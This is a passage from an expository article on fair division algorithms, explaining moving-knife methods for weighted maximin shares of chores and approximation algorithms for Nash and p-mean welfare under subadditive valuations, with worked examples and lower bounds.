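The proof must still show that no single chore breaks the limit and that the referee hands out all the chores. With the same scaling, each agent has a private division in which the bundle meant for agent j costs her at most wⱼ. Let S be the combined entitlement of everyone above the agent with entitlement w. Seddighin and Seddighin ensure that at least S/w chores have been handed out before a layer starts. Every remaining chore then costs each agent at most w. If the next chore cost some agent more than w, so would every chore before it. None of these chores would fit into her private bundles for agents with entitlement w or less, so they would all be in the bundles for agents with larger entitlements. But those bundles cost her at most S in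 total, so they cannot hold more than S/w chores that each cost more than w.

Suppose a layer uses up its tickets while some chores remain. The agent who gave up the last ticket held one throughout, so each time the knife stopped, adding the next chore would have exceeded her limit too. Since that chore costs her at most w, each bundle in the layer costs her more than (13/5)w. Seddighin and Seddighin add these costs to those of the earlier chores and find that everything assigned so far costs her more than 18/5 times the combined entitlement of all the agents who have taken part.

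Let w′ be the smallest entitlement in the next layer and S′ the combined entitlement of everyone above the agent who holds it. Because the layer is no larger than necessary, S′ is less than 9/5 of the old participants' combined entitlement, so by this bound the assigned chores cost her more than 2S′. At most S′ of this cost fits into her private bundles for the agents above her. The rest comes from chores that cost her at most w′ each, so at least S′/w′ of them have been assigned, as the next layer requires.

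The same bound implies that the procedure ends early. All the chores together cost each agent at most 1, so they run out by the time the participants' combined entitlement reaches 5/18. If the largest entitlement is 5/18 or more, the agent who holds it therefore does every chore herself. This always happens in a group of three, where the largest entitlement is at least 1/3. The other two agents then do nothing, but the allocation is still well within the guarantee because her cost is at most three times her weighted share.

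Other results are more useful for small groups. An earlier method by Wang, Li and Lu has a factor of log₂ n + 1, which is below 10.8 for up to 891 agents. Seddighin and Seddighin use a separate argument to obtain factors of about 2.06 for three agents, 2.48 for four and 2.73 for five.

The layered knife was valuable because its factor does not grow with the number of agents. Li, Wang and Xing (2025) independently found a method with a factor of 12 in *Constant Weighted Maximin Share Approximations for Chores*. In October 2026, Nguyen, Elbassioni and Rothe reduced the factor to 4.12424 without using a knife, in *Improving the Bounds on Approximating Weighted Maximin Share for Chores*. They first divide the chores fractionally by linear programming, allowing an agent to take part of a chore only if the whole chore is not too burdensome for her, and then round the result to whole chores. They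 also prove that no method can guarantee a factor below e, about 2.718. For goods with unequal entitlements, however, Farhadi and colleagues showed that no constant factor is possible, because some agent among n may get only 1/n of her weighted maximin share.

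## The moving knife inside an algorithm for Nash and p-mean welfare

The guarantees so far concern a single agent's share. A welfare measure instead gives the whole allocation one score, based on the values v₁(A₁), …, vₙ(Aₙ) that the agents place on their own bundles. Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Approximation Algorithms for p-Mean Welfare Under Subadditive Valuations*, used the discrete moving knife as one step of an algorithm that comes within a factor of 8n of the best score. The algorithm works for a family of such measures and for all subadditive valuations.

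### Scoring an allocation

The average of the agents' values rewards efficiency but ignores how unequal they are. The minimum protects the worst-off agent but ignores everyone else. Nash welfare, the geometric mean, is a compromise between the two:

Nash(A) = (v₁(A₁) × v₂(A₂) × … × vₙ(Aₙ))^(1/n).

Suppose Ann has a bundle worth 10 to her and Bob has one worth 2 to him, so Nash welfare is √20, about 4.5. If Ann gives Bob goods worth 3 to each of them, Nash welfare rises to √35, about 5.9. If the same goods are worth only 0.5 to Bob, it falls to about 4.2. Nash welfare therefore tends to rise when goods move from a richer person to a poorer one, but not if the poorer person values them too little. Nash welfare is zero if anyone has nothing.

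The units in which agents state their values do not affect which allocation has the highest Nash welfare. If Ann and Bob are the only agents and Ann switches from pounds to pence, her values rise a hundredfold and the Nash welfare of every allocation rises tenfold, so the same allocation remains the best. *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* (2023) describes this as letting each agent use a "different currency". The average lacks this property, since Ann's values in pence would outweigh Bob's in pounds.

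Garg, Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2019), in *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Submodular Valuations through (Un)Matchings*, note that three fields arrived at Nash welfare independently. It is John Nash's 1950 solution to the bargaining problem, matches a fairness rule for sharing network capacity, and coincides with the outcome of a market in which everyone starts with the same income. With additive valuations, an allocation that maximizes Nash welfare is envy-free up to one good.

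The average, Nash welfare and the minimum all belong to the family of p-means:

Mₚ(A) = ((v₁(A₁)ᵖ + … + vₙ(Aₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

The p-mean welfare is the agents' average utility when p = 1. It approaches Nash welfare as p approaches 0, and the minimum utility as p falls towards minus infinity. Lower values of p give more weight to the worst-off agents.

For example, Ann and Bob share a painting and eight coins. The painting is worth 8 to Ann and 6 to Bob, and each coin is worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob. Both have additive valuations. The table compares three allocations in which Ann gets the painting. Bold marks the best score that any allocation can reach.

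| Ann's bundle | Ann's value | Bob's value | Average (p = 1) | Nash (p = 0) | p = −1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 8 | 16 | **12** | **11.31** | 10.67 | 8 |
| Painting, one coin | 9 | 14 | 11.5 | 11.22 | **10.96** | 9 |
| Painting, two coins | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10.95 | 10.91 | **10** |

Researchers usually consider only p ≤ 1 because higher values favor unequal allocations. With p = 2, giving Bob all nine goods would score 15.6, while the first allocation in the table would score only 12.6.

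### Subadditive valuations and value queries

A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are worth at most the sum of their separate values. For example, a second umbrella may add little value for someone who already has one. The empty bundle is worth nothing, and adding a good never lowers a bundle's value. Additive, submodular and XOS valuations are all subadditive.

There are too many bundles to list a value for each, so an algorithm gets information about such a valuation through value queries, in which the referee names a bundle and an agent reports its value to her. An efficient algorithm may make only a polynomial number of queries.

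Finding the best allocation is hard even when all the values are known. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) reports that, with additive valuations, guaranteeing more than about 93.5% of the highest Nash welfare is NP-hard, as is guaranteeing more than half of the highest possible value for the worst-off agent. Researchers therefore look for algorithms with an approximation factor c, meaning that the result always reaches at least 1/c of the best possible welfare.

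### Matching with foresight

A simple approach is to give each agent one good, choosing the matching that maximizes the product of the agents' values, and then hand out the remaining goods arbitrarily. This matching can be found quickly because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and fast methods exist for finding a matching with the largest sum.

Nguyen and Rothe showed that this matching has an approximation factor of m − n + 1 for m goods and n agents. If the optimal Nash welfare is positive, every agent receives at least one good in the optimal allocation, so nobody receives more than m − n + 1. By subadditivity, the best good in each agent's optimal bundle is worth at least 1/(m − n + 1) of the bundle's value. Giving each agent that good is a possible matching, so the chosen matching does at least as well. The bound is useful when there are few goods, but it gets worse as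 their number grows, even if the number of agents stays the same.

Matching can also go wrong because it ignores what agents will receive later. In an example adapted from Garg and colleagues, Ann and Bob divide a piano and 100 books. Ann values the piano at 101 and each book at 1. Bob values the piano at 100, one particular book at 1, and the other books at 0. Giving Ann the piano and Bob his book yields a product of 101, while giving Bob the piano and Ann a book yields 100, so the first matching is chosen. Bob doesn't value any of the remaining books, so Nash welfare ends at √200, about 14. Giving Bob the piano and Ann all the books would have achieved 100.

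To choose well, the referee must know that Ann can expect plenty from the remaining goods and Bob cannot. The 2020 algorithm captures this in a benchmark:

ℓᵢ = 1/(2n) × (agent i's value for the goods left after removing the 2n goods whose loss hurts her most).

The matching then maximizes the product of the sums vᵢ(g) + ℓᵢ, where g is the good that agent i receives. For Ann, removing the piano and three books leaves 97 books, so her benchmark is 97/4 = 24.25. Bob's is zero. The product is now 125.25 × 1 = 125.25 if Ann gets the piano and 25.25 × 100 = 2,525 if Bob does, so the matching gives it to Bob.

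### Why the algorithm uses estimates

With additive valuations, the referee finds the benchmark by sorting an agent's goods and removing the 2n most valuable. Under more general valuations, the goods with the highest individual values need not be the ones whose removal lowers the agent's value most, because some of them may duplicate others. Svitkina and Fleischer (2008), in *Submodular Approximation*, showed that even for submodular valuations, no algorithm that makes polynomially many value queries can find the least valuable set of a required size with a guaranteed approximation factor much below √(m/ln m).

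The proof hides a set of goods with low combined value among ordinary goods. Suppose 498,000 agents share a million goods. The benchmark then depends on the 4,000 goods that are together worth least to an agent. Under one valuation, a bundle is worth the number of goods in it, up to 4,000. A second valuation is the same, except that at most 80 goods from a secret set of 4,000 add value to any bundle. The least valuable set of 4,000 goods is worth 4,000 under the first valuation and 80 under the second, so the benchmarks differ by a factor of 50.

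A query can reveal the difference only if the bundle contains more than 80 secret goods. But a bundle of 4,000 goods, chosen without knowing which goods are secret, contains 16 of them on average, and the chance that it contains more than 80 is less than one in 10²⁰. Much larger bundles contain more secret goods but almost certainly reach the maximum of 4,000 in both cases.

Barman and colleagues avoid this problem without computing the benchmark, by starting with an estimate that is certainly high enough and lowering it until the agent receives that much.

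1. Each agent i starts with an estimate γᵢ equal to her value for all the goods. If at most 2n goods have any value to her, her estimate is 0.
2. The referee matches each agent to one good so as to maximize the product of the sums vᵢ(g) + γᵢ, and sets the matched goods aside. Let G be the set of goods that remain.
3. If some agent values a single good in G at 1/(2n) of G or more, she takes it as her bundle and sits out the rest of the round. The referee removes the good from G and repeats this step for as long as possible.
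4. The other agents share G by the discrete moving knife. Each has a threshold of 1/(2n) of her value for G at the start of the sweep. Any leftovers go to one of them.
5. The referee compares each agent's bundle from steps 3 and 4, without her matched good, with her estimate. If every bundle is worth at least the estimate, all agents keep their bundles and matched goods, and the algorithm ends. Otherwise he multiplies the estimate of each disappointed agent by 1 − 1/m, takes back all the goods, and returns to step 2.

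If the algorithm stopped there, the referee could match an agent to a poor good because he overestimated how well she would do in the sweep, and she could end up with too little. The last step prevents this because the algorithm ends only in a round in which everyone receives what the matching assumed. An agent who receives that much in one round may receive less than assumed in the next, because a new matching leaves different goods for the sweep.

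### The sweep with subadditive values

The sweep must give every agent a bundle worth at least 1/(2n) of her value for G. At most n agents take part, and each values every good in G at less than 1/(2n) of her value for G, since otherwise she would have taken such a good in step 3.

Suppose agent i is still waiting when someone else takes a bundle. As in the previous section, she valued that bundle at less than her threshold before the last good was added. The last good is also worth less than vᵢ(G)/(2n) to her, so by subadditivity she values the whole bundle at less than vᵢ(G)/n.

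After k agents have left, subadditivity also means that she values everything they took at no more than k times this amount. One more use of it gives

vᵢ(remaining goods) ≥ vᵢ(G) − vᵢ(goods taken) ≥ (1 − k/n) vᵢ(G).

While agent i waits, at most n − 1 others have left, so the remaining goods are worth at least vᵢ(G)/n to her. That is twice her threshold, so she will reach the threshold before the goods run out.

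The fixed threshold of 1/(2n) is safe to use without knowing how large the goods are, although the proof leaves the last agent goods worth twice that much. Suksompong's higher threshold from the previous section also works for subadditive valuations, because its proof uses the same inequality. But if some goods are only just too small for step 3, that threshold drops to (n + 1)/(2n²), which for ten agents is 5.5% of the total instead of 5%. Anything higher could leave the last agent short if large goods happened to complete the earlier bundles.

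### Where the factor 8n comes from

The rest of the proof links the sweep to the best possible allocation. It has four steps.

**Every bundle is worth at least the benchmark.** The matching removes n goods and step 3 removes at most n more. So whenever an agent takes a bundle, in any round, the set G that determines her threshold lacks at most 2n of the original goods. By the definition of the benchmark, G is worth at least 2nℓᵢ to her, whichever goods are missing. Her bundle is worth at least 1/(2n) of that, which is ℓᵢ.

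**The estimates never fall far below the benchmarks.** The referee lowers an agent's estimate only if it exceeds the value of her bundle, and that value is at least ℓᵢ. Each reduction multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/m, so it never falls below (1 − 1/m)ℓᵢ. Each estimate can therefore fall only a limited number of times, so the algorithm stops. Barman and colleagues bound the number of rounds by a constant times nm log(nmR), where R is the largest ratio between an agent's values for two goods that she wants.

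**One good and the benchmark make up for a whole bundle.** Let Nᵢ be agent i's bundle in an allocation with the highest Nash welfare, and let gᵢ be her favourite good in it. Then

vᵢ(gᵢ) + ℓᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Nᵢ)/(4n).

If gᵢ alone is worth at least vᵢ(Nᵢ)/(4n), the bound holds. Otherwise every good in the bundle is worth less than that, so the 2n goods that the benchmark leaves out are together worth less than 2n × vᵢ(Nᵢ)/(4n), or half of vᵢ(Nᵢ). By subadditivity, the remaining goods are worth at least half of vᵢ(Nᵢ). The benchmark is at least 1/(2n) of their value, and therefore at least vᵢ(Nᵢ)/(4n).

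**Putting the two parts together costs another factor of 2.** Giving each agent i the good gᵢ is a possible matching, because the optimal bundles do not overlap. The matching that the referee chose in the last round has at least as large a product of the sums vᵢ(g) + γᵢ. In that round, every agent also received a bundle worth at least γᵢ. With additive values, her matched good and her bundle would together be worth at least vᵢ(g) + γᵢ. With subadditive values they may overlap in usefulness, and she can be sure only of the larger of the two, which is at least half their sum. Multiplying these bounds over all agents and taking the n-th root gives

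Nash(result) ≥ 1/2 × (1 − 1/m) × 1/(4n) × Nash(best) = (1 − 1/m) × Nash(best)/(8n).

The factor 1 − 1/m means that this argument, which is the published one, falls slightly short of 8n. A tighter version of the third step closes the gap. The goods that the benchmark leaves out number at most 2n, and those that belong to Nᵢ are each worth at most vᵢ(gᵢ). Therefore

2nℓᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Nᵢ) − 2n·vᵢ(gᵢ), and so vᵢ(gᵢ) + ℓᵢ ≥ vᵢ(Nᵢ)/(2n).

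This is twice as good as before and needs no separate cases. The resulting allocation then has at least a fraction (1 − 1/m)/(4n) of the maximum Nash welfare, and this fraction is at least 1/(8n) with two or more goods. With many goods, the algorithm's approximation factor is close to 4n.

The older bound of m − n + 1 is smaller than 8n when there are fewer than about nine goods per agent, but 8n does not depend on the number of goods. For submodular valuations, Garg and colleagues had already achieved a factor on the order of n log n, which is also independent of m, but their algorithm can lose a factor on the order of m when valuations are only subadditive.

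### The painting and the coins

The example with the painting has additive valuations, so the referee can use the exact benchmarks and needs only one round. With two agents, each benchmark leaves out the four goods that the agent values most, which for both Ann and Bob are the painting and three coins. The other five coins are worth 5 to Ann and 10 to Bob, and dividing by 2n = 4 gives benchmarks of 1.25 for Ann and 2.5 for Bob.

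The referee then compares the possible matchings.

| Matching | Ann: good + benchmark | Bob: good + benchmark | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann painting, Bob coin | 9.25 | 4.5 | 41.6 |
| Ann coin, Bob painting | 2.25 | 8.5 | 19.1 |
| One coin each | 2.25 | 4.5 | 10.1 |

Ann gets the painting and Bob gets a coin. Seven coins remain, worth 7 to Ann and 14 to Bob, so their thresholds are 1.75 and 3.5. No single coin reaches either threshold, so step 3 does nothing. When the referee adds a second coin to the bundle, it reaches both thresholds. If Ann wins the tie, she takes those two coins, and Bob takes the next two and the three left over.

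Ann ends with the painting and two coins, worth 10 to her, and Bob with six coins, worth 12 to him. Nash welfare is √120, about 10.95, and the optimum is √128, about 11.31. The algorithm reaches 97% of the optimum, although the general guarantee for two agents is only 1/16. If the leftovers had gone to Ann, the values would have been 13 and 6, and Nash welfare would have been 78% of the optimum.

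Using estimates gives the same allocation but takes longer. Ann's estimate starts at 16 and Bob's at 22. In every round the matching and the sweep turn out as before, and the sweep gives Ann two coins worth 2 in total and Bob five coins worth 10 in total. Each time an agent is disappointed, the algorithm multiplies that agent's estimate by 8/9. Bob's estimate drops below 10 after seven reductions and Ann's drops below 2 after 18, so the algorithm stops in the 19th round. The final estimates are about 1.92 for Ann and 9.65 for Bob, both above the exact benchmarks.

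When valuations are additive, exact benchmarks also improve the guarantee to a factor of 2n, or 4 in this example, because nothing is lost through estimation or through combining the matched good with the swept bundle. Garg and colleagues prove the same factor for their algorithm SMatch, on which the 2020 algorithm builds. SMatch uses a similar first matching, but instead of a sweep, it hands out the remaining goods through further matchings, one good per agent at a time.

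For additive valuations, however, other methods are better than either algorithm. They guarantee a constant factor of e^(1/e), about 1.45, for any number of agents, and *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm* (2026) improves on that factor.

### Other values of p

To aim for a different p-mean, the referee changes only the matching in step 2, picking the one that maximizes that p-mean of the sums vᵢ(g) + γᵢ.

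| Aim | Matching to choose |
|---|---|
| 0 < p ≤ 1 | largest total of (vᵢ(g) + γᵢ)ᵖ |
| Nash welfare (p = 0) | largest product of vᵢ(g) + γᵢ |
| p < 0 | smallest total of (vᵢ(g) + γᵢ)ᵖ |
| Minimum | largest value for the agent with the smallest vᵢ(g) + γᵢ |

For negative p the total has to be small because a power with a negative exponent shrinks as its base grows.

The factor of 8n also holds for p-mean welfare. The first three steps of the proof compare one agent's value with her own benchmark or her own optimal bundle, so they do not depend on p. The last step needs only that a p-mean does not fall when an agent's value rises and that it halves when every agent's value halves, which is true for every p.

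When p is very negative, the powers become impractical to compute, but the referee can maximize the minimum instead. Barman and colleagues show that once p is −n log₂ n or lower, the p-mean exceeds the minimum by a factor of at most 2^(1/n). If x is the smallest of the n values, the sum of the p-th powers is at least xᵖ. Because p is negative, the p-mean is therefore at most x × n^(1/|p|). The factor n^(1/|p|) equals 2^(1/n) when p = −n log₂ n and is smaller for lower p. For ten agents, the p-mean is at most 7.2% above the minimum for every p below about −33.

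In the painting example, every p from 1 down to minus infinity leads to the same matching and so to the same allocation. This allocation gives values of 10 and 12. Its minimum is the highest possible, and its average is 11, compared with a highest possible average of 12. It is partly luck that one allocation does well by every measure, because the algorithm guarantees a factor of 8n for each p separately, and a different p may lead to a different matching.

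A similar change allows for unequal entitlements. If agent i has weight wᵢ, the aim becomes a weighted geometric mean, and the referee multiplies agent i's logarithms in the matching by wᵢ. The factor of 8n still holds. In November 2026, Chen, Feng and colleagues still cited the 2020 result as the known guarantee for subadditive valuations with value queries alone, in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*.

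### A loss that grows with the number of agents

The painting example may give too favourable an impression, because a loss proportional to n can occur even when no two agents want the same good.

Suppose ten agents share ten blocks of 20,001 small goods each. Every agent values each good in her own block at 1 and all other goods at 0. The best allocation gives each agent her own block, so Nash welfare is 20,001.

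The matching gives each agent one good from her own block, which leaves 20,000 goods there. Her threshold is 1/20 of that, or 1,000. Suppose the knife passes through the blocks one after another. Agent 1 takes the first 1,000 goods of her block and leaves. The referee starts a new bundle with the other 19,000, which only agent 1 valued, and continues into the second block. After another 1,000 goods, agent 2 calls out and takes the whole bundle. The same happens in each later block. Agent 10 also gets the rest of her own block, which is left over at the end.

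Nine agents end with 1,001 goods that they value, and the tenth with 20,001. Nash welfare is about 1,350, so the algorithm loses a factor of 14.8. With n agents and large enough blocks, the loss is about

(2n)^((n − 1)/n),

which is 190 for 100 agents and approaches 2n in relative terms as n grows. The analysis of the algorithm therefore cannot be improved to anything better than a linear factor.

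If the goods alternate between the blocks, every bundle contains about 1,000 goods from each block, and nine agents again get about a twentieth of what they want. Lowering the estimates doesn't change this, because each round has the same outcome. Suksompong's higher threshold would give each of the nine agents about twice as much, but the loss would still be proportional to n.

The weakness is that an agent leaves as soon as she has 1/(2n) of the total, even if nobody else wants the goods that come next. If agents took turns instead, each would keep picking from her own block until she had all the goods she wants. SMatch also finds the optimal allocation here. Garg and colleagues found a loss proportional to n for SMatch only when weights are unequal. In their example, one agent's weight is far larger than everyone else's, and the others like her goods very slightly more than their own.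 The others take most of her goods in the early rounds, leaving her with about 1/n of what she would have in the best allocation. Garg and colleagues suspect that SMatch does better when all weights are equal.

The knife is useful because picking goods one at a time can fail badly when valuations are only subadditive. Garg and colleagues give a two-agent example, shown here with 1,000 goods. Half of the goods suit Ann and the other half suit Bob. Each agent values a bundle at the number of goods in it that suit them, or at 1 if it contains goods but none that suit them. The best allocation gives each agent the 500 goods that suit them, for a Nash welfare of 500.

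Every good is worth 1 on its own, so Ann may start with one that suits Bob. No single good then raises the value of her bundle, because a bundle with one good that suits her and one that doesn't is still worth only 1. She therefore has no reason to prefer the goods that suit her. If ties are broken badly, she collects all 500 goods that suit Bob, he collects those that suit her, and each bundle is worth 1.

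With the sweep, Ann does not have to judge goods one by one. Even if the matching gives both agents an unsuitable good, each still values the remaining goods at 499. Their thresholds are just under 125, so neither can leave with a bundle until it contains 125 suitable goods. Nash welfare is then at least 125, a quarter of the optimum, whatever order the goods come in.

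## When a linear factor is the best possible, and when it is not

In the block example, the moving-knife algorithm loses a factor proportional to n, which simple turn-taking would avoid. But if the referee can ask agents only what particular bundles are worth, every efficient algorithm does almost as badly on some subadditive valuations. If he can also ask what agents would buy at given prices, much smaller losses are possible, and the best methods do not use a moving knife.

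### A partition that value queries cannot find

The hard examples use XOS valuations, each of which is the maximum of several additive valuations. Suppose a cook will make either a pasta or a curry. For the pasta, tomatoes are worth 3, basil 2 and rice nothing. For the curry, tomatoes are worth 1, rice 4 and basil nothing. A bundle is worth its value in the better dish, so tomatoes and basil are worth 5 together, and adding rice leaves the value at 5. XOS valuations are subadditive because each part of a bundle is worth at least as much in its own best dish as in the best dish for the whole bundle.

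Barman and colleagues prove the lower bound in their 2020 paper by adapting a construction of Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira. In a version with 10,000 agents and 100 million goods, the plain valuation of a bundle is either the number of goods in it, capped at 100, or a thousandth of the number of goods in it, whichever is larger. A bundle of 60 goods is worth 60, one of 50,000 is worth 100, and one of 200,000 is worth 200. If every agent has this valuation, their average value is at most 110 in any allocation, because the capped count adds at most 100 per agent and the thousandths add at most 100,000 across all agents, or 10 each on average.

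Now suppose we divide the goods at random into secret sets of 10,000, one for each agent. Each agent values a bundle at its plain value or at the number of goods it contains from her secret set, whichever is larger. If every agent receives her own secret set, each gets a value of 10,000, about 90 times as much as before.

Value queries almost never reveal the difference. A bundle of 100,000 goods, chosen without knowledge of the secret sets, contains ten of an agent's secret goods on average. Her answer changes only if the bundle contains more than 100 of them, and the probability of that is less than one in 10⁶⁰. Smaller bundles contain fewer secret goods on average, and larger ones would need more than ten times their average number to change her answer. Even after a trillion queries, the referee has almost certainly received only plain values. He must then choose the final bundles without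 knowing the secret sets, so the agents almost certainly value them at no more than 110 on average.

With more agents, the gap can grow almost in proportion to n. For any fixed ε > 0, an approximation factor of n^(1−ε) requires exponentially many value queries. This holds for Nash welfare and every other p-mean with p ≤ 1, because none of them exceeds the average, and all of them equal n when every agent has a bundle worth n. The bound is on the number of queries, not computing time, so it does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

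The moving-knife algorithm's factor of 8n is therefore nearly the best possible in this setting. Another method could have a smaller constant or improve the factor by something like log n, but no method could improve it by a fixed power of n.

The hard example needs many goods. Barman and colleagues note that matching each agent to one good achieves a factor of m/n for Nash welfare, which improves on the older bound of m − n + 1. If agent i's optimal bundle contains kᵢ goods, the best of them is worth at least 1/kᵢ of the bundle. The geometric mean of the kᵢ is at most their average, m/n. For ten agents, matching alone therefore guarantees a better factor than 8n whenever there are fewer than 800 goods. Using whichever method has the better guarantee gives a factor on the order of √m.

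The older factor of m − n + 1 also holds for every p below 0, because an optimal allocation then gives everyone at least one good. For p strictly between 0 and 1, an optimal allocation may leave someone with nothing, and guaranteeing a factor of m − n + 1 is NP-hard even for additive valuations.

Chaudhury, Garg and Mehta independently reached a linear factor for p-mean welfare in 2020 using a different method. According to Barman and colleagues, their method builds on ways of finding allocations that are approximately envy-free up to any good, meaning that removing any one good from another person's bundle would roughly eliminate envy of it. The resulting allocations satisfy one of two approximate versions of this condition and are also envy-free up to one good. The discrete knife with a threshold of 1/(2n) offers no such guarantee. Since no method can improve much on a linear factor with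 value queries, the limit on envy seems a good reason to prefer the approach of Chaudhury, Garg and Mehta.

### Asking what an agent would buy

In a demand query, the referee announces a price for every good, and the agent names the bundle she would buy. She chooses the set S that maximizes

vᵢ(S) − (total price of the goods in S).

Asking each agent one such question solves the example with the secret sets. If every good costs 1/2, an agent gains 5,000 by buying her secret set, which is worth 10,000 to her. Under the plain valuation she could gain at most 50, by buying 100 goods, so she names exactly her secret set.

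Demand queries can replace value queries, since a polynomial number of them is enough to find the value of any bundle, but the example shows that the reverse is not true. People answer something like a demand query whenever they shop, but choosing the best of all possible bundles can be much harder than valuing one.

XOS valuations allow a third kind of question, the XOS query, in which the referee names a bundle and the agent returns the additive valuation that determines its worth. If he asks the cook about tomatoes and basil, she answers with the pasta values, which show how much each ingredient contributes. XOS queries do not always reveal the secret sets. When the referee asks about all 100 million goods, the agent reports a thousandth for each good, because the plain value of 100,000 exceeds the 10,000 from the secret set.

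### The knife as a benchmark

*Sublinear Approximation Algorithm for Nash Social Welfare with XOS Valuations* (Barman, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) presents the first algorithm with a factor below linear, on the order of n^(53/54). The algorithm uses demand and XOS queries, and the discrete moving knife is one of its steps.

1. The referee matches each agent to one good so as to maximize the product of the values, and sets these goods aside. He repeats this about log n times to build up a reserve. He then makes one more matching, and the agents keep the goods from it.
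2. He tosses a coin for each remaining good to divide the goods into two halves.
3. The agents share the first half by the discrete moving knife, with each agent counting only goods that are small for her.
4. The referee distributes the second half so as to make the total of the agents' capped values, explained below, nearly as large as possible.
5. He gives each agent one good from the reserve, choosing the matching that maximizes the product of the agents' final values.

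To handle large goods, the reserve contains a different good for each agent that is worth at least as much to her as the best good in her optimal bundle. If that best good is worth at least about 1/√n of the bundle's value, the last matching can bring her within a factor of order √n of her optimal value.

The other steps are mainly for agents whose optimal bundles consist of small goods. For them, the coin tosses almost always leave a reasonable part of the bundle in each half. If no good is worth more than 1/√n of a bundle, the chance that a given half holds less than a third of the bundle's value is at most e^(−√n/18). Added up over all agents, this bound is about 0.2% for 100,000 agents but exceeds 1 for 10,000, so it is useful only for very large groups.

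Before the sweep, the referee deletes from each agent's list any good worth at least 1/(16n) of the agent's total value for the goods still on it, and repeats this until only small goods remain. The agent's threshold is 1/(16n) of her value for those remaining goods, and she is sure to reach it for the same reason as in the 2020 algorithm.

The referee does not know the optimal allocation, but the deletions do not harm an agent if the part of her optimal bundle in this half consists of sufficiently small goods. As long as that part is still on her list, the whole list is worth at least as much as the part, so no good in that part is large enough to delete. The sweep therefore gives her at least 1/(16n) of the part's value. Together with the good she kept in step 1, this guarantees every agent who depends on small goods at least 1/(64n) of the value of her optimal bundle.

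A linear factor like this was already known. The 2021 algorithm uses it as a benchmark for dividing the second half. Let bᵢ be agent i's value for the good she kept and her bundle from the knife together. The referee scores a bundle S from the second half by how many times larger it is than her benchmark, with a cap of √n:

scoreᵢ(S) = min{√n, vᵢ(S)/bᵢ}.

The published version divides all scores by n, which makes no difference. Maximizing a total is usually a poor way to get high Nash welfare, because one agent may receive nearly everything. Here each agent can contribute at most √n, so a high total means that many agents have improved greatly on their benchmarks.

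In the difficult case, at least 26/27 of the agents depend on small goods and have benchmarks below 1/(4√n) of the value of their optimal bundles. The second half contains at least a quarter of the value of each of those bundles, so giving these agents their optimal goods from it would bring each of them to the cap. The total score would then be at least 26/27 of n√n. The referee can reach at least 2/25 of this, or about 0.077 × n√n. The remaining agents, at most 1/27 of the group, contribute no more than 0.037 × n√n. The agents with low benchmarks must therefore contribute at least 0.04 × n√n, which is possible only if at least n/27 of them have scores on the order of √n.

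These n/27 agents are now within a factor on the order of √n of their optimal values, and the others are within a factor on the order of n. Leaving out constants, the loss in Nash welfare is

(√n)^(1/27) × n^(26/27) = n^(1/54 + 52/54) = n^(53/54).

If the difficult case does not arise, at least n/27 agents already do this well without the second half, and the same calculation applies.

To raise the total score, the referee moves goods between agents. He uses XOS queries to find how much each good contributes to its current holder's score, and sets its price at twice that amount. Unassigned goods are free. He then asks each agent which bundle she would buy, excluding goods that alone would fill more than half of her cap, and trims the bundle to stay below the cap. If she gets it, the previous holders lose at most half its price, while it is worth at least the full price to her. As long as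 the total is below the 2/25 mark, some agent with a low score can gain clearly more than the others lose. The referee needs at most 225n exchanges.

In the block example with 10,000 agents and large enough blocks, the 2020 algorithm loses a factor of about 20,000. The knife in the 2021 algorithm gives nearly every agent even less, about 1/320,000 of her block, but the capped step raises this about 42-fold. The loss is then about 7,600, and it grows with √n instead of n. However, the general guarantee is of purely theoretical interest, because with the constants in the published proof it is better than 8n only for groups of more than about 10²¹⁸ agents.

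### Constant factors without a knife

Two years later, *A constant factor approximation for Nash social welfare with subadditive valuations* removed the approximation factor's dependence on n. The algorithm needs only demand queries and works for all subadditive valuations, including XOS ones. It still begins by setting matched goods aside and ends by matching them again, but in between it uses lotteries instead of a moving knife.

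The referee computes a lottery over bundles for each agent, so that the lotteries together use each good at most once on average. An agent's average value from her lottery becomes her target. If the referee drew a bundle for everyone at once, several agents might win the same good and others might win almost nothing, which would make the Nash welfare very low. He therefore first adjusts the lotteries so that every bundle an agent can win is worth roughly her target. He then serves the agents in rounds, each time giving a fixed fraction of them a fixed fraction of their targets and leaving enough goods for the rest.

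Agents served in later rounds may get much less, but there are fewer of them. If half the agents get half their targets, a quarter get a quarter, an eighth get an eighth, and so on, the loss in Nash welfare is only a factor of 4:

(1/2)^(1/2) × (1/4)^(1/4) × (1/8)^(1/8) × … = 1/4.

The full proof gives a factor of about 375,000, so the moving-knife algorithm's guarantee of 8n is still better for groups of fewer than about 47,000 agents. The moving-knife algorithm requires only value queries. For XOS valuations, Kulkarni, Murhekar, Rivkin and Khuller also obtain a constant factor, using demand and XOS queries, in a paper due to appear in 2027.

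For submodular valuations, an algorithm can achieve a constant factor using only value queries. The first such factor was 380, and a simpler algorithm that combines matching with local improvements reduced it to just over 4. Chen and colleagues report that Bei, Feng, Hu, Li and Zhang have since achieved 3.56 + ε, even when agents have unequal weights.

For additive valuations, *A Better-than-e^(1/e) Approximation Algorithm* also starts from lotteries. An earlier method for turning them into an allocation lost at most 1/e in the average logarithm of the agents' values, which corresponds to a factor of e^(1/e), or about 1.45. The loss is that large only if an agent's lottery gives her, on average, a total of about 0.63 very valuable goods, and otherwise only small goods. When most agents are in this position, the new method assigns the very valuable goods first, then gives the recipients' small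 goods to the agents who missed out. This improves the factor by a constant that the paper does not specify.

For submodular valuations, achieving an approximation factor below e/(e − 1), about 1.58, is NP-hard. Barman and colleagues (2021) prove that the same limit holds for XOS valuations unless the referee asks exponentially many demand and XOS queries. They show that finding an allocation that beats this limit would reveal whether many private lists have an entry in common, which takes a lot of communication when the lists are long. The limit therefore applies to any kind of query with answers of reasonable length.

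### Unequal weights and the worst-off agent

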